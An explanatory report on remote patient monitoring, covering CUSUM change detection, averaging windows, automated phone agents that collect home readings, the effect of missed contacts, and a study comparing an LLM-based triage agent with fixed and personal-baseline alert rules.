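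None of this shows how much overtreatment happens, because Rose and Keenan both calculated how often results mislead but didn't track the prescriptions that followed. The diabetes study described earlier found that physicians often leave treatment unchanged after high readings. This harms patients who need a higher dose, but it accidentally protects some who don't. Software that alerted physicians to every high reading could weaken that protection.

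Glasziou and colleagues suggest control limits, a simple method from factory quality control that filters out most false alarms. A clinician acts if one reading is more than 3 SDs from the target, or if two or three successive readings are more than 2 SDs away. For the man in the example, those limits are 145 and 140 mmHg. A single reading would exceed 145 by chance only about once in 740 checks.

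The drawback is slow detection of modest changes. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, a chart that compares each reading separately with limits of 3 SDs takes an average of 44 readings to detect a lasting shift of 1 SD. For a man who measures monthly, that is more than three and a half years.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Several slightly high readings in a row can be convincing even if none of them is remarkable. The CUSUM algorithm, short for cumulative sum, puts a number on this. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain the method, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed for quality control. It needs two descriptions of the readings, one for a patient who is unchanged and one for a patient who has got worse. It then works as follows:

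1. For each new reading, calculate how probable it would be if the patient had got worse, divide by how probable it would be if she had not, and take the natural logarithm. This log-likelihood ratio is positive when the reading favours deterioration and negative when it favours no change.
2. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
3. Raise an alert when the total reaches a chosen limit, b.

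Without the reset, a year of normal readings would build up a large negative total, and a real deterioration would have to cancel all of it before triggering an alert.

When the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a reading x adds (d/s²) × (x − m − d/2) to the total log-likelihood ratio, where m is the patient's usual level, d is the rise to be detected and s is the SD of the noise. For a usual pressure of 130, a rise of 5 and a noise SD of 5, this becomes (x − 132.5)/5. A reading of 132.5, halfway between the old level and the new one, adds zero.

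| Day | Reading (mmHg) | Contribution | Running total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 131 | −0.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 138 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 129 | −0.7 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 126 | −1.3 | 0 (reset) |
| 5 | 137 | +0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 134 | +0.3 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 140 | +1.5 | 2.7 |

A fixed limit of 135 would have produced three alerts that week. With b at 6.9, CUSUM produces none, although its running sum has started to rise over the last three days.

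Raising the limit b makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. Veeravalli and Banerjee give two results that hold well when false alarms are rare. While the patient is unchanged, the average time between false alarms is at least e^b readings. After a change, the average delay is about b divided by the average amount each reading adds to the total, called the information per reading. For normal noise, that amount is d²/(2s²), so a rise (d) of 5 with noise (s) of 5 gives 25/50, or 0.5.

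Suppose a clinic will accept one false alarm per patient every 1,000 days. With daily readings, b must be the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, so the delay is about 6.9/0.5, or 14 days. With monthly readings, 1,000 days contain only about 33 readings, so b can be as low as the natural logarithm of 33, about 3.5. The delay is then about 3.5/0.5, or 7 readings, which take seven months.

These approximations are pessimistic. Tables from SAS, another maker of statistical software, give more exact figures. A limit of 5 produces one false alarm every 931 readings and detects the rise after an average of 10.4 readings, so daily measurement detects it in about ten days. A limit of 2 produces one false alarm every 39 readings and detects the rise after an average of 4.5. With monthly measurement, the first reading comes on average half a month after the rise (the T/2 rule), so the total delay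 is about four months. The difference in delay between daily and monthly measurement is smaller than the rough formulas suggest but still very large.

When patients measure daily, reducing false alarms adds little delay. By the rough formula, cutting them from one in 1,000 days to one in 10,000 per patient raises b by 2.3, which delays detection by less than five days. A clinic with 1,000 patients would then have a false alarm about every ten days instead of every day. If its patients measured monthly, the same tenfold reduction would add almost five months.

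CUSUM can perform less well on real data. *KAISEN* (2026), which concerns software for auditing clinical risk models rather than patients, tests it on 48 runs with an artificial shift. Doubling the alarm limit cut false alarms from 59 to 11, but it also raised the average detection lag from 1.5 to 2.9 time windows and reduced the number of runs in which CUSUM detected the shift from 41 to 38. The average lag excludes the missed shifts, which are the worst failures.

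### When the assumptions fail

No rule with the same limit on false alarms has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting a change than CUSUM, provided that the change is sudden, its size is known in advance, and each reading's noise is independent of the others. The calculation also needs the patient's usual level and the amount of noise. Home monitoring meets few of these conditions fully.

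The example's noise SD of 5 mmHg is too low for a single daily reading. *Hospital Is Not the Home* (Wilkes, Kramer and colleagues, 2024) reports on home blood pressure readings from 5,418 patients. On a typical day, about 20% of systolic readings differed from the previous day's by more than 20 mmHg. Independent noise with an SD of 5 would produce such a jump about 0.5% of the time, and the SD of 11.8 that Morris and colleagues found would produce it about 23% of the time. With an SD of 11.8, the approximate delay for one reading a day grows from 14 days to 77. Taking several readings a day would remove part of the added delay.

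Overestimating the size of the change also delays detection. According to the SAS tables, a chart built to detect a 5 mmHg rise needs an average of 38 readings to detect a rise of 2.5, compared with 10.4 for the full rise. This is because a rise of 2.5 puts the average reading at the halfway point, where it adds nothing to the total, so the total reaches the limit only through chance runs of high readings.

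Gradual changes cause a similar problem. If a patient's blood pressure rises by 1 mmHg a month, her average reading stays below the halfway point for the first two and a half months. Daily measurement can then do little to shorten the delay, because most of it comes from the slow progress of the disease.

Joan's fluid builds up much faster. Suppose her clinic runs CUSUM on her daily weight to detect a rise of 1 kg, with noise of 0.7 kg and the same limit of 6.9. Leaving the noise aside, her gain of 200 grams a day adds nothing to the total on the first two days, 0.2 on the third and 0.6 on the fourth, and the total passes the limit on the eighth. That improves on the guideline limits, but she may already be in the ambulance by then.

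The weakest assumption is probably that the readings are independent. Suppose a bad cold raises a man's blood pressure by 8 mmHg for a week. Each daily reading adds an average of 1.1 to the CUSUM total, which reaches 7.7 by the seventh day and exceeds the limit. CUSUM treats the one cold as seven separate pieces of evidence. Monthly readings would have counted it at most once, and might have missed it.

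The trial data show signs of the same problem. Participants in the analysis by Morris and colleagues sent about 25 readings in the first monitoring week. If those readings had been independent, averaging them would have cut the noise from 11.8 mmHg to about 2.4 mmHg. Rose and colleagues studied a different selection of participants from the same trial and found noise of about 5 mmHg. The two figures may not be exactly comparable, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that blood pressure also varies from week to week, and extra readings within a week can't remove that variation. The true advantage of daily over monthly readings is therefore smaller than the example suggests. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe versions of CUSUM for dependent readings, but using them requires knowing how the readings depend on one another.

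The winter rise in blood pressure is real, lasts for months and is about the size the chart is designed to detect. Unless the formula's usual level changes with the season, many patients will trigger an alert every autumn.

A patient's usual level must first be estimated. In *Home-Based Connected Devices Combined With Statistical Process Control*, a pilot study in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs, patients collected data intensively for three months. The researchers then made a separate CUSUM chart for each measurement and each patient, based on the variation during periods without a flare-up. Clinical teams could change a patient's limits if there were too many false alerts. This is sensible, but three months is a long time to wait for a working alarm, and if a patient slowly deteriorates during those months, her "normal" level will include that decline.

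A personal baseline can be very useful where it is quick to establish. Wilkes and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells home monitoring, describe a study of 28 hospital patients receiving CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment with modified immune cells that can cause dangerous inflammation. An alarm set two standard deviations above each patient's usual temperature detected signs of this inflammation a median of 184 minutes before standard care did. A fixed temperature limit detected them only 22 minutes before standard care.

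### Averaging windows

Averaging is a simpler way to combine readings, and most monitoring systems already use it. The noise in an average of n independent readings is the noise in one reading divided by the square root of n. If each reading has noise of 5 mmHg, the average of seven has noise of about 1.9 mmHg, so a 5 mmHg rise is much easier to see in the average than in a single reading.

Averaging readings delays the detection of lasting changes and makes short episodes harder to see. If a man's blood pressure rises by 5 mmHg and stays there, his seven-day average rises by about 0.7 mmHg a day and takes a week to show the full increase. If his pressure jumps by 14 mmHg for one day, the average rises by only 2 mmHg. Medians can hide short episodes even more completely. If a patient's oxygen level is low for 25 minutes of an hour and normal for the rest, the hourly median is normal.

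Wilkes and colleagues describe an older man at home with a skin infection whose oxygen level fell when he rolled over in his sleep. A nurse phoned his caregiver, who woke him and sat him up, and a finger probe showed a normal level. The wearable monitor still showed a low one because its software displayed a median over a longer period. The caregiver asked about the discrepancy, but both devices were working. The detailed recordings showed three separate episodes, and a sleep study later confirmed sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Wilkes and colleagues doubt that the discovery helped a man in his nineties much.

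Assessing vital signs over shorter time windows can trigger many more alarms. In one home programme for CAR-T patients, alarms went off when the median of a vital sign over 30 or 60 minutes crossed a limit. Thirty patients triggered 670 alarms in four months, or about 22 each. A similar programme used 15-minute windows, and six patients triggered 436 alarms in one month, or about 73 each, with no notable difference in outcomes. Six patients are too few to rule out a benefit from the shorter windows, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

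For blood pressure, the averaging window can sometimes be shorter than current advice suggests. NICE recommends a week of home readings, and the first day is usually discarded because people tend to be tense. Morris and colleagues compared this with shorter schedules in 84 people. In the first month, a three-day average differed from the standard one by an average of 3.7 mmHg in either direction. After six months of practice, the difference fell to 2.9 mmHg. The researchers conclude that three days are enough for experienced patients unless their readings are close to a treatment limit. The exception matters because a 3 mmHg error that is harmless at 120 could easily change a prescription at 134.

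### Measuring daily without deciding daily

Frequent readings do harm when each one can trigger a decision. In the calculation behind Rose and colleagues' advice to measure once a year, a single week's result decides whether a patient counts as having high blood pressure, so each additional test is another opportunity for a mistake. More readings help if a person or software accumulates the evidence before deciding. Daily readings in the CUSUM example detect a change within two weeks because each one helps to separate a lasting rise from noise.

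Glasziou and colleagues also separate measurement from treatment decisions: a patient may measure her blood pressure every day but decide on treatment with her doctor once a month. They cite asthma research in which quality control charts of peak flow (how fast a person can breathe out) detected flare-ups four days earlier than conventional methods. But they also cite a trial in which children who measured peak flow only when they had symptoms had milder asthma, fewer days with symptoms and fewer healthcare visits than children who measured it every day.

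The alert rule also changes how much work a set of readings creates. *Simulated case management of home telemonitoring* applied different alert rules to the same records of people with heart failure. A rule of thumb for weight gain generated 556 alert episodes, while a method that looked for trends in moving averages of weight generated 314. Fewer alerts are an improvement only if the moving-average method still catches the patients who are getting worse.

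Fixed limits remain useful for large, sudden changes. By JMP's figures, a chart that judges each reading alone detects a shift of 3 SDs after an average of 2 readings, slightly faster than CUSUM at 2.6. If a patient's oxygen level collapses, the response should not wait for more readings. A monitoring programme can use a high fixed limit for emergencies and a running total for smaller changes that develop over days or weeks.

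## How an agent collects reports from patients between visits

Methods such as CUSUM can combine only the readings that arrive, and at home the patient has to supply most of them. An agent therefore has to keep asking for them, often for months. Software was doing this before today's large language models existed. *Conversational Agents Supporting Self-Management in People With a Chronic Disease* (Peerbolte, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, most of them at an early stage. Most of the agents communicated by text and followed fixed rules. Hospitals have also tested agents that telephone patients, many of which also follow a script and use AI mainly to understand what the patient says.

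### One contact, step by step

Suppose an agent calls Joan in week 7. Early morning is the best time to get her weight because she can step on the scale before she eats or dresses. Choosing how often to call is harder. In *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues (2025) scheduled contacts one to two days after patients left hospital, at two weeks, and then monthly for five months. One trial listed in the review *Remote Patient Monitoring in Heart Failure* sent patients four text messages a day. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (Ba, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system tested in Beijing that sets the frequency according to each patient's risk, which it recalculates as new data arrive.

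Joan may not pick up. In the Beijing trial, only 2,720 of 5,498 automated voice calls (49.5%) connected. If each attempt had the same chance of connecting, independent of the others, three attempts would reach about 87% of patients. The real share is probably lower, because someone who is in hospital or has lost her phone will miss all three. Trivedi and colleagues' system made three attempts and then sent a link to an online survey with the same questions.

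Once Joan answers, the agent asks about her symptoms and turns her replies into data. *LOLATAO* (Santamaría, Antón-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for 50 Spanish patients taking anticoagulants, drugs that reduce clotting, for atrial fibrillation. Haematologists wrote the questions, listed the possible answers and marked those that should raise an alert, such as a missed dose or bleeding. The voice agent, LOLA, converted speech to text and stored the coded answers in a database. Fixed answers are easy to compare from month to month, but they may miss symptoms that aren't on the list.

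Next the agent needs a reading, which a connected scale can send automatically or Joan can read aloud. The Beijing system also extracts laboratory values from photographs of paper reports. Each method can introduce errors, so the agent should check that the value is possible, has the right units and fits with recent readings. A weight of 28 kg is probably 82 with the digits swapped. If Joan is 1.2 kg heavier than yesterday, the agent can ask whether she is wearing a coat and have her weigh herself again, which would have spared the nurse a call in week 3.

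Rechecking only surprising readings can bias the record. Because of regression to the mean, a second reading after a high one tends to be lower even when part of the rise is real. If the agent keeps whichever value looks more normal, it will hide some true deteriorations. Storing both values avoids this.

The follow-up question depends on what Joan has said. If she says she slept badly, the agent can ask whether she was breathless lying down and how many pillows she used. It then stores her answers and readings with the time, the source and the name of whoever was speaking, and passes them on for a decision about urgency. It should also store failed attempts to reach her, because a missed call can be informative.

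### Memory between conversations

When Joan reports using an extra pillow in week 7, the agent can recognize this as a change only if it remembers that she slept flat in week 2. Memory also lets the agent follow up on unresolved matters, such as whether she collected her new tablets, without repeating questions she has already answered.

*Multicall Memory in an AI Care Agent for Chronic Care Management* (Sanz Ausin, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way for an agent to remember patients between calls. After each call, a language model compares the transcript with a list of short facts about the patient. It adds new facts, updates those that have changed, and deletes those that are obsolete or contradicted. A further check discards sensitive material such as passwords and political opinions. At the next call, the model that talks to the patient receives the whole list and selects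 what to mention.

This design seems better suited to conversation than to monitoring. An update should combine old and new information, but if it keeps only "sleeps on two pillows", the change from one pillow disappears from the list. If a patient who used to take her diuretic every day says she has stopped, the contradiction matters more to a nurse than either fact alone. The database keeps earlier versions, but a monitoring agent would need to see them, with dates.

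The study measured how the agent's use of memory related to call length and patient satisfaction, but not whether it improved care. It covered 4,415 calls with 4,189 patients, whose average age was 72. Each additional memory the agent mentioned was associated with a call 2.47 minutes longer, but there was no clear link with satisfaction. Patients averaged 1.05 calls each, and an agent has nothing to remember on a first call, so only 250 calls used any memory.

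Sanz Ausin and colleagues interpret the longer calls as a sign of engagement, but a longer call may be a drawback for someone who receives one every week. They acknowledge that long calls also give an agent more chances to bring up stored memories, and among completed calls the difference shrank to 0.54 minutes per memory. They argue that the link persisted within the 250 calls that used memory, but the confidence interval printed for that result (3.14 to 5.73) doesn't contain the estimate (1.83), so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The researchers did not assess whether the memories were accurate or helped anyone notice a patient getting worse. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, employed or paid all the researchers.

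### How many patients answer

HealthDay (2025) reports on a study in which voice agents using generative AI called 2,000 patients whose records did not show that their blood pressure was under control. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, so most were probably older adults. The agents asked for a recent blood pressure reading or had patients take one during the call, and a clinician reviewed the results. Over ten weeks the agents reached 85% of the patients, 67% of those reached completed the call, and 60% took a reading that met the programme's requirements.

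If each percentage refers to the group before it, 1,700 patients answered, about 1,140 finished the call and about 680, roughly a third of the 2,000, gave a usable reading. That many readings is useful, but the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many a letter or a human caller would have obtained. The researchers also report closing 1,939 gaps in blood pressure records. However the percentages are read, the calls can't account for that many, so other work presumably contributed. Closing the gaps raised the score for blood pressure control in Medicare Advantage's star ratings from one star to four, but better records can raise that score without lowering anyone's blood pressure.

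Patients who answer one call may not keep answering later ones. Trivedi and colleagues tracked responses for six months in a randomised trial at a Sydney hospital, with 82 patients assigned to automated calls and 21 to usual care. Patients completed 75.6% of the first contacts but 47.4% of the seventh. A contact counted as complete if the patient answered at least half of the questions.

Part of the decline occurred because the calls stopped after another company bought the firm that supplied them. The researchers sent the remaining contacts as online surveys. Patients completed 67% of the contacts made by phone and 53% of those made only by survey. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that conversation is more appealing than a survey. That may be true, but the surveys mostly came later in the programme, when interest might have faded anyway.

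The takeover also ended recruitment at 103 of a planned 385 patients. After six months, the group receiving calls scored 2 points higher than the control group on a 100-point quality-of-life scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points lower to 12 points higher. The result is therefore consistent with a useful benefit, no benefit or some harm. Quality of life improved significantly within the group receiving calls, but the control group's average also rose, and people often improve after leaving hospital.

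Other programmes have kept patients answering for longer. In LOLATAO, patients completed 91% of 480 monthly follow-up calls, which lasted a little over three minutes each. The calls produced 296 alerts, and doctors intervened after 55 of them. Santamaría and colleagues say the agent saved haematologists 110 hours a year. This figure comes from a formula that assumes the agent is 20% more efficient than a person, and all the calls together lasted only about 32 hours.

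### The heart failure pilot

*Conversational AI for remote monitoring in heart failure* (2026) comes closest to Joan's case. An AI system telephoned 86 outpatients every week to ask about symptoms and vital signs, while 40 others received usual care. Patients completed 3,919 of 4,272 scheduled calls (91.7%), which generated 1,962 alerts, or about one for every two completed calls. Nurses reviewed the alerts, which led to 648 actions. About 87% of these were calls from a nurse, and 8%, or roughly 50, were medication changes. The work took nurses 2.4 minutes per patient per week, or about three and a half hours a week for all 86 patients.

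After 12 months, the rate of death or admission for heart failure was 61% lower in the group that received calls (hazard ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.96). One patient in that group died of cardiovascular causes (1.2%), compared with four in the other group (10.0%). The rate of heart failure admissions alone was 57% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 84% lower to 13% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect. Scores on a heart failure questionnaire improved by 7 points, while measures of general health, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

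Weekly calls and fewer than one medication change per patient seem unlikely to have prevented most of those deaths. Patients were not randomised, so those who received calls may already have been healthier or better at looking after themselves. The researchers treat the outcomes as exploratory and call for randomised trials. The figures for completed calls and nurses' time are more convincing, because they don't depend on the comparison group.

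### How missed contacts lengthen the interval

If a patient often misses an agent's daily calls, her reports will be more than a day apart on average. Suppose the agent prompts her every T days and she answers each prompt independently with probability p. If she begins to deteriorate at a random time, the next prompt comes T/2 days later on average. She misses an average of 1/p − 1 prompts before she answers one, and each missed prompt adds T days. The mean wait from the start of deterioration to her next report is therefore T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

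With daily prompts and p = 0.6, this gives 1/0.6 − 0.5, or about 1.2 days, compared with half a day if she always answered. Her answers come 1.7 days apart on average, and the wait is longer than half that (about 0.8 days) because the gaps are uneven, as with irregular clinic visits.

| Contacts | Share completed | Mean wait if none were missed | Mean wait with missed contacts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
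| Daily prompts (example) | 60% | 0.5 days | 1.2 days |
| Weekly calls in the heart failure pilot | 92% | 3.5 days | 4.1 days |
| Monthly calls in LOLATAO | 91% | 15 days | 18 days |
| Monthly contacts at the end of the Sydney trial | 47% | 15 days | 48 days |

Missed contacts hardly matter when prompts are daily, because another prompt soon follows, but when contacts are monthly, missing them can cancel the benefit of monitoring. If patients kept answering at the rate seen at the end of the Sydney trial, the mean wait would be 48 days, slightly longer than the 45 days at a clinic that sees every patient every 90 days without fail.

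### When silence is a symptom

Patients may miss prompts because they are ill, but the formula assumes they miss them at random. Suppose Joan answers 60% of daily prompts when she is well and 20% when she is getting worse, because she is exhausted or asleep. The mean time from when she starts getting worse to her next answer is then 4.5 days instead of 1.2, so an agent that only waits for that answer is slowest to respond when she most needs help.

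The agent can do better by treating the silence as evidence. The probability that Joan misses three prompts in a row is 0.4³, or 6%, if she is well, and 0.8³, or 51%, if she is getting worse. Three days of silence are therefore eight times as likely during a deterioration. If the agent previously put the chance of deterioration at 1%, it should now put it at about 7.5%, which is enough to justify a call from a person but not an ambulance. In a CUSUM total, each missed prompt would add 0.7 and each answered prompt would subtract 1.1, before counting what she said. These numbers depend on how often Joan usually answers, so the same silence would be more alarming in someone who never misses a day and would mean little in someone who answers twice a week.

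Patients with heart failure seem to weigh themselves less often before they are hospitalized, visit an emergency department or die. In *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, Haynes, Tancredi and colleagues (2020) studied 538 people for up to 180 days after they left hospital. They compared each patient's weeks with that patient's other weeks, so differences between diligent and careless people alone don't explain the result. Each extra day of weighing in a week was associated with a 10% lower rate of hospital stays, emergency visits or death in the following week, and a 19% lower rate of death alone. If those effects multiply over seven days, a week without any weights would be associated with about twice the event rate of a complete week, and more than four times the death rate. The estimate for deaths is based on only 49 deaths.

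Haynes and colleagues doubt that the monitoring itself explains this. A patient who stops weighing herself may also have stopped taking her tablets, or may feel too weak to stand on the scale. They propose that monitoring software alert nurses to lapses as well as abnormal readings. But lapses are so common that an alert for every missed day would overwhelm the nurses. Patients sent a weight on only 53% of the days when they could have, less often at weekends and in December, and some gaps came from faulty equipment.

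Questionnaires provide similar evidence. In *Relationship between reasons for intermittent missing patient-reported outcomes data and missing data*, researchers later reached patients who had missed a questionnaire because of a hospital admission or because they felt physically or mentally unwell. These patients scored worse than on their previous questionnaire in 10 of 22 areas, including fatigue and physical functioning. If an agent fills such a gap by assuming that nothing has changed since the last answer, it will tend to record sick patients as healthier than they are.

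But missing data precedes only some admissions. *Implementing remote patient monitoring in lung transplant care* reports 73 unplanned hospital admissions. In nine cases, the patient had sent no vital signs during the week before. Data had arrived in the other 64, yet only 31 admissions followed an escalation in the previous seven days. Some of the remaining admissions may have been impossible to foresee, but getting patients to send data was clearly not the only obstacle.

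### What patients cannot report, or report wrongly

An agent that relies on patient-reported data can learn only what the patient feels, remembers or measures. No question would have revealed the rise in Joan's heart pressure in week 5. Even the symptoms patients report may be a weak guide to who will need hospital care. In *Safety and effectiveness of remote monitoring and prioritization of patients*, staff reviewed symptom reports from 200 people waiting for a new heart valve and escalated 120 of them. They had escalated 67% of the patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, only slightly more than the 60% they escalated overall.

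In LOLATAO, doctors checked patients' answers against medical records or with the patient, which gives some idea of which answers to trust. All 19 patients who reported bleeding were right, as were all 17 who reported an emergency visit, but only 8 of 14 reports of poor kidney function were correct. Among the 16 patients taking older anticoagulants, which require regular blood tests, 15 at least once did not know how well controlled their clotting was, and 12 said that their control was poor. Nine of those 12 were correct according to the paper's table, but only a quarter were according to its text. Either way, patients seem reliable about events they have experienced and much less so about laboratory results, which an agent would do better to take from the medical record.

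People also overestimate their own diligence. In *Self-reported recall and daily diary-recorded measures of weight monitoring adherence*, 184 of 216 patients with heart failure described their weight monitoring as optimal, but only 107 had diary entries for at least 80% of days. Those 107 had fewer than half as many heart failure admissions per year as the rest. Patients who merely said they monitored well had no fewer admissions than those who said they didn't. An agent should therefore ask "What did you weigh this morning?" rather than "Are you weighing yourself?" In LOLATAO, 42% of patients reported missed doses, but nobody checked this with pill counts, so these reports may also be inaccurate.

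Some patients withhold information. Cancer outpatients interviewed for *Human-Centered Design and Iterative Refinement of Tools and Methods* were reluctant to "bother their doctor", and often kept quiet about pain, severe nausea or having stopped a medicine. Patients might find these things easier to mention to an agent, which is never busy. But the lead investigator of TeleTAVI, a study of the voice agent LOLA after heart valve procedures, thinks patients like talking to LOLA because they know a doctor or nurse is behind it. If so, some of the reluctance may carry over to agents.

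Wearable sensors do not rely on patients to report honestly, but their data can also have gaps. In the cancer study, patients completed about 90% of symptom questionnaires, but more than half of the 50 patients had missing activity data, often because they had not worn, charged or synchronised the device.

### Who stops answering, and who never starts

Patients tire of monitoring at different speeds. In Haynes and colleagues' study, patients sent the fewest weight readings in the first week after leaving hospital and the most between days 26 and 60, before a gradual decline. *Patterns in the Use of Heart Failure Telemonitoring* followed 150 stable Dutch patients for a year. About three quarters sent their weight at least three times a week for 42 weeks or more, but the share who visited their online health record fell from 93% to 39%. Patients appear to keep up a quick habit, such as sending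 their weight, for longer than optional reading.

Replies can also drop for practical reasons, not only because patients get bored. *Feasibility and Acceptability of mPallCare, a Digital Health Intervention* describes symptom reporting by 32 people with advanced cancer in a Ugandan refugee settlement. They completed 67% of scheduled reports, and responses declined over six weeks. Problems with translation, internet connections and access to devices all contributed, and asking fewer questions would not have fixed them.

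Completion rates also leave out people who never take part. Haynes and colleagues excluded 184 of the 722 patients assigned to monitoring from their analysis because those patients sent fewer than three weights. LOLATAO required a mobile phone and competent Spanish, and excluded people whose hearing loss or other condition might interfere. The Sydney trial accepted only English speakers with mobile phones, and its patients were 64 years old on average, compared with about 75 for Australians with atrial fibrillation. The Beijing trial required a patient or caregiver who could use a smartphone, and its app did not run on some phones. Of the 549 patients given the system, only 243 completed even one cholesterol questionnaire in three months, the trial's minimum for having used it.

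Old age alone need not exclude patients from reporting to an agent. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI-based virtual voice assistant successfully bridges care gap for heart patients* (2024) reports that TeleTAVI used ordinary telephone calls. Its patients, whose average age was 81, completed 94% of the calls, with relatives or caregivers answering 11%. *Frailty-Based Remote Monitoring in Older Adults With Heart Failure* describes a programme in which family members, home nurses or care-home staff often fill in the questionnaire for frail or confused patients.

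Letting a relative answer for the patient keeps people in the programme who would otherwise drop out, but it changes the data. A daughter may notice confusion that her mother would never report, yet not know that her mother is breathless at night. If the daughter answers one week and the mother the next, the agent may mistake the difference between their answers for a change in the mother's health.

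## How an agent decides which reports need a clinician

When a patient or relative sends an answer or a reading, the software has to decide whether a clinician should see it, and how soon. Clinicians call this triage. Undertriage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and overtriage means rating it as more urgent than it is.

### One reading, three methods

Suppose a man's home monitor sends a systolic blood pressure of 172 mmHg. Over the past 30 days his readings have averaged 165, with a standard deviation of 8. A threshold rule with a limit of 140 raises an alert, as it has almost every day this month. A rule based on his personal baseline raises no alert, because the reading is only 0.9 standard deviations above his average. An agent checks his record before deciding whether to alert a clinician. If his physician raised his dose three days ago and will see him next week, the reading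 can probably wait. If he left hospital last week after a stroke and hasn't collected his tablets, the same reading may need a call today.

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in March 2026. They work for AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors chronically ill people at home and built the agent Sentinel. Their fixed thresholds triggered an alert for any one of many conditions. These included a systolic pressure above 140 or below 100 mmHg, a fall of 20 mmHg since the previous reading, an oxygen level below 94% (88% for people with COPD), and a weight gain of more than 0.91 kg in a week.

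That last limit is stricter than the guideline limits that missed Joan. Her gain of 200 grams a day would cross it on the fifth day. But if her weight has noise of 0.7 kg, the second of two readings taken a week apart will be enough higher to cross the limit about 18% of the time when nothing has changed.

The personal baseline used the patient's readings from the previous 30 days. The method classed a new reading as needing monitoring if it was more than 2 standard deviations from the average, urgent if it was more than 3, and an emergency if it was more than 4. Similar rules covered large jumps between consecutive readings and runs of unusual ones. If a patient had fewer than ten earlier readings, the method labelled the new one "not an issue", which is risky for someone who has just come home from hospital with a new monitor.

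### How a personal average hides illness

Under the 3 SD rule, the man's reading in the example would count as urgent only above 189 mmHg. For a woman who averages 120 with an SD of 5, the threshold would be 135. The method detects change from a patient's own average, so a dangerous level that has lasted a month looks normal.

Gradual decline causes a related problem because it pulls the average along. If a measurement rises by the same amount every day for a month, today's value exceeds the average of the previous 30 days by 15.5 times the daily rise. The SD of those 30 values is about 8.7 times the daily rise, so today's reading is about 1.8 SDs above average however steep the rise is, and it reaches the limit of 2 only if noise pushes it over. The rule for sudden jumps helps only when the daily rise is large compared with the patient's usual day-to-day changes. After a week of steady gain,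 Joan's weight would be about 1.6 SDs above her average, so this method would probably miss her gain too. CUSUM avoids the problem as long as the patient's usual level stays fixed.

### The Sentinel study

Kim and colleagues used 500 readings that 340 patients sent over 24 hours on a weekday in 2026. There were 228 blood pressure readings, 195 oxygen readings and 77 weights. The patients were 70 years old on average and had a median of 19 recorded conditions. About a third had heart failure.

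The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, and could use 21 tools, most of them for retrieving parts of a patient's record. For every reading, it looked up the patient's demographic details, diagnoses, drugs, recent encounters with health services and past measurements. It then chose what else to retrieve, such as clinicians' notes or summaries of phone calls. It made about 10 tool calls per reading, averaging 14.2 for readings it classed as emergencies and 8.7 for readings it dismissed. The researchers restricted it to information that existed when the patient took the reading.

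It then chose one of four levels: emergency (contact the patient within 60 minutes), urgent (within 24 hours), monitor (review within 14 days) or not an issue. It was instructed not to escalate solely because a patient had many illnesses, a long-uncontrolled disease or no recent contact with a clinician. When immediate danger was possible but uncertain, the tie-breaking rule was to favour "emergency".

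Three physicians and three nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, graded the same readings under the same definitions. Each reading went to three of the six, and the majority vote became the standard. The researchers dropped 33 readings because all three graders chose different levels. Of the remaining 467, the majority graded 24 as emergencies and 80 as urgent. The table counts a reading as flagged if a method classified it as urgent or an emergency.

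| | Agent | Fixed thresholds | Personal baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity | 88.5% (92 of 104) | 98.1% (102 of 104) | 18.3% (19 of 104) |
| Specificity | 85.7% (311 of 363) | 59.2% (215 of 363) | 93.9% (341 of 363) |
| False alerts | 52 | 148 | 22 |
| Missed readings | 12 | 2 | 85 |

The personal baseline labelled 11 of the 24 emergencies "not an issue". Kim and colleagues attribute its misses to chronically abnormal values that it treated as normal. Some may instead come from patients with too few earlier readings, but the paper doesn't report how many such patients there were.

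The choice between the agent and fixed thresholds is less clear. The agent raised 96 fewer false alerts but missed 10 more readings that the majority wanted someone to act on within a day. At least 11 of its 12 misses were urgent cases rather than emergencies. Fixed thresholds are safer by this measure if nurses can handle all the alerts, but the agent may be safer in practice if the volume makes nurses careless.

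A clinic could also combine fixed thresholds with the agent. The thresholds flagged 250 of the 467 readings, including all but two of the important ones. If the agent had examined only those 250, it would have lost at most two of its 92 correct alerts, raised no additional false ones and skipped nearly half the readings. The researchers didn't test this combination, but it looks attractive based on these counts.

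The fixed thresholds were also a weak baseline for comparing false alerts. A systolic pressure of 141 was enough to flag a patient for contact within 24 hours, which few clinicians would want. Raising the limit to 160 would have cut false alerts but probably missed more cases. The study tested each method at only one setting, so it can't show how close well-chosen thresholds would have come to the agent's performance.

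### Emergencies, repeatability and cost

The agent found 23 of the 24 emergencies, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to about 79%. It labelled 56 readings as emergencies, and only 41% of those labels matched the majority. The published counts imply that the majority had called 23 or 24 of the other 33 urgent, so most of the disagreements were about how quickly to respond. For the remaining nine or ten, the majority saw no need to contact the patient within a day.

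To test repeatability, Kim and colleagues ran the agent five times on each of 100 other readings. It gave the same label all five times for 83 of them, and its "urgent" labels were the least stable. Clinicians who graded 20 readings repeatedly were consistent on about 76% of them, with individuals ranging from 55% to 95%. Consistent labels are useful to a nurse who has to act on them, but they can still be wrong, as with a threshold rule, which always gives the same reading the same label.

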